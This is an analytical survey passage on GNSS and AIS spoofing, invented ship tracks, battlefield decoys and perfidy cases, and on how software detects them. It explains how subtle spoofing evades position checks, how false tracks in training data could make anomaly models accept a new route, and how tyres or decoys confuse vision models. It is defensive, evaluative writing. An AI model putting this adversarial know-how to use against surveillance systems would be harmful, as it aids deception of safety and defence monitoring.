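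*High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) does combine them, using a detector that confirms an attack on a car only after suspicion persists. In the main test, the detector flagged 84.8% of spoofed samples and 0.27% of genuine ones, and it confirmed every attack. In a scenario from outside the main test's dataset, it failed to confirm one attack and its detection rate fell to 75%.

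*Generative AI-Empowered Secure Communications in Space-Air-Ground Integrated Networks* (2025) cites an ADS-B detector called FlightSense with 98.87% accuracy. That figure comes from synthetic data, so it is weak evidence of performance on real aircraft traffic.

A detector can fail in new surroundings even if the attack stays the same. *IriSig-Spoof* (2026) kept the spoofing transmitter and the receiver unchanged and varied only the conditions the signal travelled through. Detectors trained on one or two set-ups were almost perfect in those set-ups. But outdoors, or without a clear line of sight to the transmitter, some did worse than chance, meaning they tended to rate false signals as more genuine than real ones. Training on more varied conditions improved the results more reliably than cleaning up the signals beforehand.

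These studies provide less evidence about the effect of changing the receiver. Abdul Razak and colleagues used a single receiver throughout. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) tuned its detector at Stanford and tested it in Norway, but with the same type of receiver and antenna in both places. Every recording combines the effects of flaws in the transmitter and the receiver. A library of fingerprints from one coastal station might therefore need new recordings before a second station could use it.

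## Measurements of false positions in ship and aircraft tracking

Ships and aircraft constantly broadcast their positions, and anyone with a suitable antenna can record the broadcasts. Researchers use these recordings to study interference with satellite navigation as it happens, without transmitting anything. The evidence is indirect because a recording contains the position the onboard receiver calculated, not the satellite signal it received.

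### Aircraft that report poor accuracy

An ADS-B message includes a Navigation Integrity Category (NIC), a number that falls as the possible error in the aircraft's position grows. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026) treats a report as degraded if its NIC is 6 or lower. The researchers needed reliable examples of interference to evaluate a satellite-based detector, so they chose the White Sands missile range, where the US authorities announce tests in advance. They counted interference as present only if a test was scheduled and nearby aircraft also reported degraded positions.

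Public maps combine such reports. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reproduces a map of the Baltic that marks an area red if more than 10% of the aircraft there had trouble. If only 20 aircraft crossed an area, trouble on three of them would be enough to mark it red.

These maps probably detect jamming better than spoofing. A jammed receiver loses satellites and its NIC falls, but in the Norwegian trial the receiver's reported uncertainty stayed small throughout a spoofing attack. An aircraft in that situation could broadcast a false position with a high NIC and never appear on the map.

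Altitude also affects the counts, because the curve of the Earth limits how far a transmitter reaches. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* uses the standard approximation

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂),

where d is the range in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A transmitter 100 metres up can reach a ship's antenna 20 metres above the water from about 60 kilometres away, but an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 450. In ERR News' *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions*, an air traffic controller gives this as the reason why interference that affects aircraft high above Estonia does not reach Tallinn Airport. A few transmitters can therefore affect thousands of flights and hardly any ships.

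### Circles, straight lines and an airport

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* reports the most detailed public measurement at sea, covering more than 367,000 ships from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Its software predicts each ship's next position from its previous movement. It flags a reported position as implausible if it is more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots or is on land. The software records an episode when at least 70% of the reports in half an hour are implausible. It found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, and most lasted less than an hour.

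A faulty transponder, or two ships using the same identity number, can also cause such jumps. In Hamburg, where nobody had reported spoofing, the software flagged 0.8% of ships, about the same share as worldwide, so a flag on one ship is weak evidence of spoofing. The researchers therefore looked for zones where many ships jumped at the same time, and found 31. Half of these zones involved ships from 30 or more flag states, which would be hard to explain by faults or by crews acting together.

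The false positions often form simple shapes. Ships in the Black Sea and off China appeared to sail in near-perfect circles. Ships off Israel and Gaza appeared at Queen Alia airport in Jordan. In the Red Sea, ships appeared to jump onto straight lines tens of kilometres long. In January 2025 these lines followed the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place of a degree (about a metre), as the false track of the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground there that May. This suggests that the same source was active both times.

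The researchers consider the evidence for spoofing strong in 22 of the 31 zones, 13 of which have outside corroboration. The count of 22 may be too high, because it includes five zones in the North Sea and Baltic, two of which had irregular tracks. The paper describes such tracks as the hardest kind to distinguish from ordinary faults.

However, the method misses subtle attacks. The software predicts positions across gaps of up to seven minutes between reports. In that time, the false drift in the yacht experiment added up to about 200 metres, far below the 5-kilometre limit.

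*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) also requires several ships to jump between the same areas. It found recurring events in the Baltic, the Black Sea, the Haifa area and elsewhere. But where traffic was dense, its filters still let through some errors unrelated to spoofing, such as apparent jumps back to port.

### A satellite that could not have heard the ship

Another check uses the place where a message was received. In *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes*, Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst for the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, describes ships that seemed to circle over the Californian coast while they were thousands of miles away. The Log reports that he worked out where the ships really were partly from the areas that the receiving satellites covered at the time.

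The following example uses assumed numbers. A satellite at height h can receive AIS only from ships above its horizon, which lies at a distance along the ground of

s = R·arccos(R/(R + h)),

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and the angle is in radians. For a satellite 550 kilometres up, s is about 2,560 kilometres. Suppose the satellite was above the North Sea when it received a message that gave a position at Point Reyes. Point Reyes is about 8,400 kilometres from there, so the position must be false, and the ship was somewhere within 2,560 kilometres of the point below the satellite.

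A second satellite can narrow down the ship's position. If it received the ship's next message a few seconds later, while above a point 4,000 kilometres from the point below the first satellite, the ship was in the overlap of the two circles. That overlap is at most about 1,120 kilometres wide, measured along the line between the circles' centres.

The satellite in this example has about 4% of the Earth's surface in view at once, so the check would expose most false positions chosen at random. It rarely exposes a ship that reports a position 200 kilometres from its true one, because both positions are usually in view. Shore antennas provide a tighter check because they normally receive signals only from ships within about 60 miles.

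### Counts for the Baltic, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean

Six states around the Baltic counted nearly 123,000 flights affected by GNSS interference between January and April 2025. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* reports that the states traced the interference to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov. *Thousands of flights in Europe affected by Russian GPS jamming* (Volokita, 2025) reports that it affected 27.4% of flights in the region in April, and more than 42% in some areas. These figures combine jamming and spoofing, so they don't show how many aircraft calculated a false position.

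National authorities that count reports or cases publish much smaller numbers. Sweden's Transport Agency received 733 reports in the first eight months of 2025, compared with 495 in all of 2024 and 55 in 2023, according to Polskie Radio. Latvia's air traffic service recorded 1,276 cases in 2025 and 848 in the first ten months of 2026, 27.7% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (LETA's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026)). The decline may not have lasted, since Katola reports two large waves of interference across northern Europe in November 2026.

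Counts can also change while the transmitters stay the same. An Estonian official told ERR News that he expected interference to increase mainly because warmer water helps it spread across the surface of the Gulf of Finland.

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* counted between 902 and 2,297 affected ships in the Black Sea over the winter of 2024–25, mostly near Sevastopol, Sochi and Novorossiysk. The range for the eastern Mediterranean and the Red Sea together was 58 to 1,002. The lower figures include only ships with a sustained episode, while the upper ones include every ship with at least one implausible report. The researchers matched peaks off Gaza to escalations in the fighting and hypothesise that air defences caused the peaks.

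### Counts for the Gulf

Interference was already common in the Gulf before 2026. The Maritime Executive's *New Warning of Numerous Reports of Global Navigation and AIS Interference* (2025) reports that Qatar told all shipowners to suspend navigation that October because of a "technical fault in GPS". Interference rose sharply after the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. The figures below appear in Hunt's *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (2026), Shukla's *GPS Jamming Explained* (2026), Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) and The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

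| Period in 2026 | Count | Who counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | More than 1,100 ships | Windward, a shipping intelligence firm | Hunt |
| 28 February to 3 March | 655 ships, 1,735 events | Lloyd's List Intelligence | Hunt |
| 7 March | More than 1,650 ships | Windward | Shukla |
| 24 hours to 10 March | More than 600 events | Joint Maritime Information Center | Schuler |
| June | 970 ships a day | An expert witness to the UK Parliament | The National |

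Windward counted more ships in one day than Lloyd's List Intelligence did in four, so the two firms probably use different criteria or cover different waters. Several reports use the term "jamming" for cases in which ships appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant or on Iranian land. Jamming alone would normally leave a ship without a position, so many of these ships were probably spoofed.

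Figures in the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the UK office that collects reports from merchant ships, imply that only about 21 ships a day completed a passage through the Strait of Hormuz between early June and early July, not counting those that sailed with AIS switched off. Most of the 970 ships a day that the witness placed "in the Strait of Hormuz" must therefore have been waiting or sailing elsewhere in the Gulf, unless the interference had falsely shown them in the strait.

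In August, UKMTO said interference reports were below their March peak. By then, AIS traffic through the strait was about 90% below its pre-war level, and a ship that stays away or switches off its transponder cannot appear as spoofed. The decline in reports therefore does not show that anyone was transmitting fewer interfering signals.

Windward counted 124,235 affected ships worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. That is almost 50 times the 2,663 ships with sustained episodes in the winter of 2024–25. The war explains some of the increase, but the two counts also use different criteria, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate.

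### Crews that falsify their own position

Most of the ships in these counts reported false positions because someone else's transmitter disrupted their GPS. A crew can also falsify its own AIS messages while the ship's GPS works normally. Researchers distinguish the two by checking whether nearby ships also report false positions. The tanker *Hyperion*, which the US, the EU and the UK sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil, broadcast false inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route showed nothing unusual. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* uses this kind of comparison to estimate that between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships probably falsified their own positions.

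Insurers and ports treat a gap in a ship's AIS broadcasts as a warning sign. A crew that broadcasts a false track instead of switching AIS off avoids the gap and misleads distant observers, even though people in the port can see the ship. Global Fishing Watch found strong evidence that four tankers did this in the Black Sea between January and May 2023, probably to conceal visits to Russian ports.

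Computed tracks can be more regular than real ones. According to SeafoodSource, Bergman noticed that the reported course and speed of the tanker *Kapitan Schemilkin* lacked normal variation and that antennas far out of range had supposedly received its messages.

Comparing a ship with its neighbours works less well in a zone with heavy spoofing, because a crew that falsifies its own position there looks like another victim of the spoofing.

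### Warships that were not there

In 2021 Bergman found tracks that belonged to no real ship. His account, Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, begins with sailing boats that appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, although shore antennas had supposedly received their signals. The positions came from a website that ran simulated races. Somebody had fed them into a public AIS site, which passed them on to other data providers.

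In the second case, a Swedish newspaper reported that nine Swedish navy vessels had appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021, and the navy confirmed that the positions were false. At first Bergman could not distinguish the false positions from genuine broadcasts. But AIS messages contain much more than a name and position, because transponders also use them to coordinate with one another. He found a pattern in this extra information that was specific to the false tracks, and he searched a global database for it.

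The search found nearly 100 naval vessels, almost all American or European, with suspect tracks between August 2020 and July 2021. Bergman could compare the tracks of 15 ships from seven countries with images from two European satellites, Sentinel-1 (radar) and Sentinel-2 (optical camera). Whenever the message pattern marked a track as false, the image showed no ship at the reported position. When the same ships were broadcasting normally, the images always showed them at their AIS positions.

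Tracking data placed the British aircraft carrier *HMS Queen Elizabeth* and five other large warships about 20 miles off Ireland, but an image of the area showed empty sea. The US survey ship *Bruce C. Heezen* seemed to enter the Baltic on 23 September 2020, and four days later it was off Virginia. Even a straight line between the two positions, which crosses land, is about 6,600 kilometres long, and covering it in that time would have required an average speed of 37 knots.

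The confirmed cases are good evidence that the pattern marks false tracks. The 15 ships were neither independent of one another nor a random sample, since six were in one image and Bergman could check only tracks that coincided with a satellite pass. If they had been both, finding no exception among them would give 95% confidence that the pattern is right for at least 82% of the ships it marks. Bergman did not publish what the pattern was, which makes it harder for a forger to remove but prevents other analysts from repeating the search.

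Whoever made the tracks made them plausible by placing most of the false segments near ports and in busy waters, where warships normally use AIS. Some showed 11 warships of NATO and its allies entering Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea, and others showed two Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters. In June 2021, false tracks showed the British destroyer *HMS Defender* and a Dutch frigate sailing to the naval base at Sevastopol while a live webcam showed them in port in Odesa. Four days after the false voyage ended, *HMS Defender* actually sailed past Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots. A false track closer to the shore could have made that incident harder to judge.

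Bergman could not establish who made the false tracks or how they entered the data. Shore stations reported all of them, and satellites reported none. A station in Gdynia, Poland, reported one position near Kiel, Germany, more than 300 miles away, which suggests that the message did not arrive by radio. But other false positions came from stations near them, and several stations were involved, so a single corrupted station does not explain the tracks. It remains unclear whether anyone transmitted them by radio.

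### Matching broadcasts to satellite images

Bergman later automated the comparison between Sentinel-1 images and AIS, according to Nautilus. Such systems first find the ships in an image, many of them using a model trained on labelled examples, and then decide which broadcast belongs to which ship. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023) chooses the pairs with the smallest total distance. If ship A is 0.4 kilometres from broadcast 1 and 0.5 from broadcast 2, while ship B is 0.6 from broadcast 1 and 3.0 from broadcast 2, pairing A with 1 and B with 2 gives a total of 3.4 kilometres. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 reduces the total to 1.1.

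The software also has to adjust for time, because a ship at 15 knots moves about 460 metres in a minute. What remains unmatched can have several explanations:

| Satellite image | AIS | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | Position nearby | The broadcast is genuine, or a different ship is using the identity |
| Ship | No position nearby | The ship is not required to use AIS, has switched it off, or is broadcasting a false position elsewhere |
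| No ship | Position | The track is invented, the ship is elsewhere, or the detector missed it |

Descriptions of the method are easier to find than measurements of its accuracy. Bergman reports that Sentinel-1 reliably shows ships longer than 50 metres, although rough seas can interfere. Two trawlers of 27 and 35 metres were clearly visible in one of his images. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) describes a design for combining satellite images with ship tracks, but still lacks the labelled data to measure how precisely the design matches ships to broadcasts. The paper recommends measuring false alarms near the coast separately, because detectors behave differently there. The design does not yet handle spoofed AIS, which would require checking each ship's identity and track for consistency.

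Missed ships matter most when the aim is to find invented tracks, because a missed ship makes a genuine broadcast look false. If a detector finds 95% of ships, 50 of every 1,000 genuine broadcasts would have no matching detection. A perfect detector would give the same result if 50 of the 1,000 tracks were invented. A second image of the same track would help tell the two cases apart, especially if it came from a different type of sensor.

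Ships that are missing from AIS are common and mostly not suspicious. A Global Fishing Watch study estimated that about 75% of industrial fishing vessels are not publicly tracked, according to Popular Science's *AI and satellite data helped uncover the ocean’s ‘dark vessels’*, and the rules on who must broadcast differ between countries. Even if no hostile vessel in an area broadcast its position, a missing signal would multiply the odds that a vessel is hostile rather than a fishing boat by only 1.33 (100% divided by 75%). *DarkVesselNet* accordingly labels unmatched vessels separately from illegal ones and sends its alerts to a person for review.

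### False tracks in the data that models learn from

Some surveillance software learns from past AIS data what traffic normally looks like and raises an alarm when a track differs from it. If the data contain false tracks, the software learns to treat those as normal too. Suppose a model flags any route that accounts for less than 1% of past tracks. In an area with 2,000 genuine tracks, 21 false ones along a new route are enough to make that route look normal. A real ship could then follow it without setting off an alarm.

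Invented tracks of warships near Crimea could have this effect on a model that watches for incursions. Schuler describes how spoofing in March 2026 made ships that were stationary or sailing elsewhere appear to head for the Strait of Hormuz in straight lines. A model trained on that month's data might make the opposite error, expecting such traffic and treating a ship waiting at anchor as unusual.

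Nobody appears to have measured this effect on a working model of ship traffic. The simulated sailing races show that invented tracks can reach commercial data feeds, and the analytics firm Kpler began filtering erroneous positions in March 2026. But it is not known how many false tracks pass such filters or end up in training data.

Limits based on physics are less vulnerable to false tracks, because a tanker cannot sail at 60 knots however many false tracks the data contain. Limits derived from the data need a separate check. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* took its 5-kilometre limit from the same recordings in which it searched for spoofing. The researchers still found all 31 zones when they tried other values between 2 and 10 kilometres, so the choice of limit had little effect on where they found spoofing.

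A developer could also train only on tracks that satellite images confirm. However, Sentinel-1 passes over a given place in Europe only about every other day, so most tracks would drop out and large ships would be over-represented.

### Culprits, motives and the software's response

AIS and ADS-B data show which ships and aircraft are affected by interference, but don't locate the transmitter. *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (2025) explains how to locate it by comparing the times and frequencies at which several satellites receive its signal. Without such measurements, the source often remains disputed. Katola reports that a Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for interference over Stockholm in November 2026, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off. In the Gulf, The National describes Iran as the main source, but analysts quoted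 in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* thought that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might also be involved.

The Baltic is the best-documented case. According to Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency, the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization reviewed evidence from the six states and concluded that Russia had violated the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The motive is less certain, and aircraft would report the same degraded positions whether the interference was offensive or defensive. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), Todd Humphreys, who led the drone and yacht experiments, argues that interference from places far from the front, such as Kaliningrad, is more likely to be offensive. ERR News links a later increase in interference to Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian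 ports in the Baltic, which suggests a defensive motive.

The announced tests at White Sands show that interference can come from sources other than an enemy. It also occurs away from wars. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an episode on the night of 29 January 2026, when seven ships were approaching the Port of Long Beach.

The recordings also do not show what the recipients did with a false position. *MSC Antonia* ran aground after spoofing, so false positions can contribute to accidents. However, no public dataset shows whether a false track has ever changed a military AI system's label or recommendation. Investigators would need that system's own logs to find out.

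## Reports of deception from armed conflicts

Unlike tracking data, war reports sometimes describe both the deception and its result. Many rely on one of the warring parties, anonymous officials or a decoy's maker, and few show whether the deception fooled a person or software.

### A Red Cross bib in Colombia

On 2 July 2008, Colombian military intelligence tricked the FARC, a left-wing rebel army, into handing over 15 hostages, including the former presidential candidate Ingrid Betancourt. The rescuers posed as an international aid group that would fly the hostages to another rebel area. They arrived in a white and orange helicopter, and one wore a bib with the Red Cross symbol. The rescuers deceived people rather than a machine.

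ICRC's *Colombia, Misuse of the Emblem*, a teaching case, reprints CNN's report on the affair. President Álvaro Uribe admitted the use of the emblem after CNN described unpublished photographs of the bib. He said the officer had put it on out of fear as the helicopter was about to land among so many guerrillas. But CNN's confidential military source said the photographs were taken moments before take-off, and Colombian television later showed footage that appeared to support this. Dawn's *Red Cross slams misuse of its emblem* (2008) reports that the ICRC said the images, if authentic, would clearly establish improper use.

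Uribe apologised to the ICRC for the bib, called it one officer's mistake and said the officer would face no official sanction. Human Rights Watch (2008) argued that the footage suggested deliberate misuse from the start, and pointed out that Protocol II, the treaty on internal armed conflicts, strictly forbids combatants to use the emblem. It is unclear how much the bib helped, since the guerrillas were expecting an aid group and might have released the hostages without it, but the ban on improper use applies either way.

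### Medical clothing in a Jenin hospital

At about 5:30 a.m. on 30 January 2024, an Israeli team entered the Ibn Sina hospital in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank. Video released by the Palestinian Health Ministry shows 12 armed people in civilian clothes, several dressed as medical staff, with a wheelchair. The team killed Mohammed Jalamneh, a Hamas commander, and two brothers who belonged to Islamic Jihad. One of the brothers, Basel al-Ghazzawi, was partly paralysed and being treated there. The disguise was meant to deceive people, but it is unclear from published accounts exactly whom it deceived.

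The Intercept (2024) concluded that the team had probably broken the bans on perfidy and on executing protected people. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, but customary law also prohibits perfidy and Israel's Supreme Court accepts customary law as binding, according to the lawyer Aurel Sari, quoted in Radio Free's repost of the article, *Here Are the Laws Plausibly Broken by Israel in Its Raid* (2024). The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights (2024) and two other groups also accused the team of perfidy and of killing a wounded man who could no longer fight.

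Israel's army said that Jalamneh was planning an imminent attack and hiding in the hospital. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Ibn Sina Hospital Raid and International Humanitarian Law* (2024) that it is too early to call the raid perfidious. Dressing as a medic without displaying an emblem is not a breach in itself, and in his view customary law forbids perfidy used to kill or wound but not to capture. He speculates, based on the wheelchair, that the team may have wanted Jalamneh alive. He also notes that the team drew its weapons on the way to the third floor, after which nobody could have mistaken it for hospital staff.

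That last point is weaker than the others, because the disguise may already have served its purpose by getting the team inside. Schmitt himself thinks the relevant period reasonably includes entering the hospital. The hospital's medical director said the three men were killed in their sleep. If so, the disguise did not deceive them, and the question is whether it misled anyone who would otherwise have warned or defended them.

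### A plane with a civilian look and a military transponder

On 2 September 2025, US forces killed 11 people in an attack on a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, New York Times, January 2026) cites officials who said that the aircraft was not painted military grey, had no military markings and carried its munitions inside the fuselage. *U.S. plane used in boat strike* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, adds that the aircraft was crewed. Its type is unconfirmed. Plane-spotters photographed a white modified 737 in the US Virgin Islands around the time of the attack.

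The aircraft's transponder broadcast a military tail number, so a radio receiver would have identified it correctly, while a person or a camera might have mistaken it for an airliner. In the convoy case, the radio signals were false. Software that combined radio and visual evidence could at least have reported the contradiction.

Steven Lepper, a retired US Air Force lawyer, told the Times that the attack was a war crime if the paint had tricked the crew into neither fleeing nor surrendering. Other experts said the transponder would not affect that judgment, because the people on the boat probably could not receive its signal. In *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026), Human Rights Watch saw the reports as a further sign that internal safeguards on US operations were eroding. The Pentagon replied that every aircraft goes through a legal review before use.

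*Perfidious planes* (2026), on Duke University's Lawfire blog, defends the military by arguing that an aircrew intending to betray trust in legal protection would not broadcast a military identity. It also cites an earlier Times report in which a source said that the people on the boat had spotted a military aircraft following them. The boat turned back towards Venezuela before the strike, apparently after those on board saw the plane. That alone does not show whether they thought the plane was military, because smugglers might also turn back from a low-flying police plane.

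A third view, in an article on Just Security, is that there was no armed conflict, so the ban on perfidy did not apply, but the strike was unlawful on other grounds. According to the article, if there had been a conflict, the intent required for perfidy would probably have been missing, but attacking from an unmarked aircraft might have broken a separate rule that only military aircraft may carry out attacks.

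### Wooden launchers and a mock F-16

Decoys are far better documented than false emblems, partly because armies publish videos of strikes on decoys. In 2022 Ukraine set out wooden copies of HIMARS, a US-made rocket launcher on a truck. Russian drones filmed the copies and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea carrying Kalibr cruise missiles. The decoys drew at least ten Kalibrs in a few weeks, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*. That figure comes from one unnamed Ukrainian official who spoke to The Washington Post.

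These decoys copy a launcher's outline, which can be enough if the enemy's camera is poor. According to Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, both armies now rely on cheap, expendable reconnaissance drones because air defences threaten the better ones, and analysts have to work with low-resolution video. A copy of a Patriot air-defence launcher therefore only has to look right from high up. The report does not mention any software being used in this process, so the decoys probably deceived whoever watched the video.

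A confirmed hit on a decoy may not prove that anyone was deceived. On 26 January 2026, a Russian drone struck a full-size mock-up of an F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine. According to SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield*, both independent analysts and the Russian unit confirmed that it was a decoy. What the operators believed when they attacked is less clear.

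Decoys can protect real equipment even when the enemy knows about them. Suppose 5 launchers stand among 15 identical-looking decoys, so one strike in four hits a launcher. An analyst who learns to reject 80% of the decoys, but also wrongly rejects 20% of the launchers, would have 3 decoys and 4 launchers left to target. Four strikes in seven would then hit a launcher, but the fifth launcher would be safe as long as the analyst thought it was fake. Viktor Talanov, who makes inflatable decoys, makes a similar point in UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*, though he has an interest in selling them.

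### Tyres and painted bombers

In autumn 2023, satellite images showed tyres on the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base, and silhouettes of Tu-95s painted on the tarmac beside the real aircraft. Ukraine had by then acquired cruise missiles that, near the end of their flight, compare images from an infrared camera with stored images of the target. Tyres can break up the aircraft's outline, and a painted silhouette presents a false one. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* compares the tyres to infrared-suppressing paint on Black Sea Fleet warships, which it suggests served the same purpose.

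A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, had confirmed this explanation. According to *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, a transcript from the Washington think tank CSIS, Moore said on 13 September 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above with tyres on its wings. She called this a "classic unclassified example". In that passage she did not mention Russia, its motives or any weapon that had missed.

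She was also talking about models that learn from labelled pictures, which may not fail in the same way as a missile that compares an outline with stored images. Her remark makes the explanation more plausible but does not confirm it. Russia has not explained the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, and some observers thought they were meant to physically protect the jets from drones.

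Moore was mainly concerned about how long it takes to correct a model. If retraining takes six months, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the day after the new version arrives. Central Command was about to test whether its own staff could label new images and retrain models without an engineer's help.

### Unarmed drones

Russia sends cheap decoy drones along with armed ones. One decoy, the Gerbera, resembles the armed Geran-2, the Russian version of the Iranian Shahed-136, but is made of cheap materials, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), a report published by Carleton University in Canada. It is meant to deceive radar crews, gunners and any software that helps them. A small drone carrying a reflector can produce the radar echo of a larger one, and it can fly at a similar speed along a similar route.

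These decoys are so common that there are monthly counts. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 drones launched that month, 3,065 of them strike drones and the other 40% decoys. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that uses Ukrainian air force reports, gives the same total but puts decoys at 38%. For 2026, Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts decoys at 35 to 40% of the drones in large attacks.

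The December figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the decoys succeeded. The foundation reports that 987 drones got through, so Ukraine stopped 4,144, which is more than the number of strike drones. Even if Ukraine stopped every strike drone, it must also have stopped at least 960 to 1,080 decoys, depending on whose count one uses. It therefore spent some effort on at least about half of the decoys. If the total includes drones stopped by jamming, Ukraine may have stopped many of the decoys without firing a missile.

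Stopping a decoy can also be worthwhile. Militarnyi's *Russia Increases Intensity of Drone Launches Over Ukraine* reports that some carry reconnaissance equipment or transponders, which help guide the armed drones and locate Ukrainian radars.

Russia armed some Shahed drones with real air-to-air missiles in late 2025 and has recently fitted mock-ups to others. A Ukrainian helicopter pilot who sees a missile on a Shahed has to decide whether it is safe to approach. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser quoted in Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, said it was important to find a way to distinguish the fakes, which suggests there was no reliable method.

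Ukraine uses the same tactic against Russia. Low (2026), in *Ukraine Deploys "100s" of Decoys With Long Range Strikes, Confusing Russians*, reposts a Kyiv Post article about hundreds of drones that imitate the radar signature of ballistic missiles so that Russian crews waste munitions and reveal their positions. The claim needs some caution, because a reflector can copy the strength of a missile's echo, but radar also measures speed, and a ballistic missile comes down at several times the speed of sound. The imitation would therefore work best on a crew or program that gives little weight to speed.

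### How observers tell real from false

Most physical decoys copy one or two properties of the real object. Observers look for the others.

| Evidence | What a simple decoy lacks | Why the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | A warm engine | A launcher parked for hours is cold too, and a heater can warm a dummy |
| Radar return | The strong echo of a steel vehicle | Metal reflectors can supply one |
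| Movement | Any change of position | Crews can move a dummy, and real launchers may stay hidden for days |
| Tracks on the ground | Wheel marks that fit the vehicle | The truck that delivered the dummy leaves marks, and hard ground shows none |
| Repeated imaging | Crews, fuel trucks and other daily activity | It takes days, and cloud can block optical satellites |

Shadows expose a painted bomber particularly well. A tail fin 12 metres high casts a shadow about 21 metres long when the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, and about 7 metres long at 60 degrees. A painter could add a shadow to the tarmac, but it would match the Sun's position at only one time of day. Radar images would not show the silhouette. A missile that sees the airfield once, for a few seconds, cannot make most of these comparisons.

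An object's setting can also suggest that it is a decoy. In March 2024 Russia published a video of a strike on an apparent HIMARS launcher standing alone and uncovered. Army Recognition's *Ukraine's mastery of decoy warfare named Fortitude* describes this as surprising, because Ukrainian crews normally hide their launchers, and suggests the target was a decoy. This clue stops working once the side using decoys learns of it and hides them too.

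General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone by itself. He wanted decoys that also imitate an aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", the routine activity around it. Such decoys would be harder to tell from real aircraft by heat or repeated imaging, but each would cost much more.

### AI that sorts decoys

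The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US research group, judged in June 2025 that drones with machine vision still depended on people to tell one target from another. A decoy that fooled such a drone had usually fooled its operator first. This has begun to change. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that in October 2025 Ukraine intercepted a Russian drone that identified and selected targets by itself, and that Russia presented another, the Geran-4, in 2026.

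Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can distinguish real equipment from decoys by geometry, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Combining these properties makes sense because an inflatable launcher with the right shape may have the wrong texture and no engine heat. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also says such software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. It reports that drones now recognise targets from an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and that the models need constant new data from the front.

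Neither account includes an error rate. Recognition range cannot substitute for one, because a model that recognises a real launcher from 1 kilometre away may also mistake an inflatable one for real at that distance.

The best-documented trial also did not test whether drones could tell decoys from real vehicles. In 2026 Ukraine tested AI-guided drones from seven companies on moving ground targets, and six passed, according to the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an AI-written entry in its database of AI incidents. Most decoy vehicles stand still, so a drone could pass this test and still attack every decoy it finds. To measure how well the software recognizes decoys, testers would have to mix real vehicles with decoys the developers had never seen, and report how many of each the software accepted as targets.

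### No known case of a false emblem aimed at a machine

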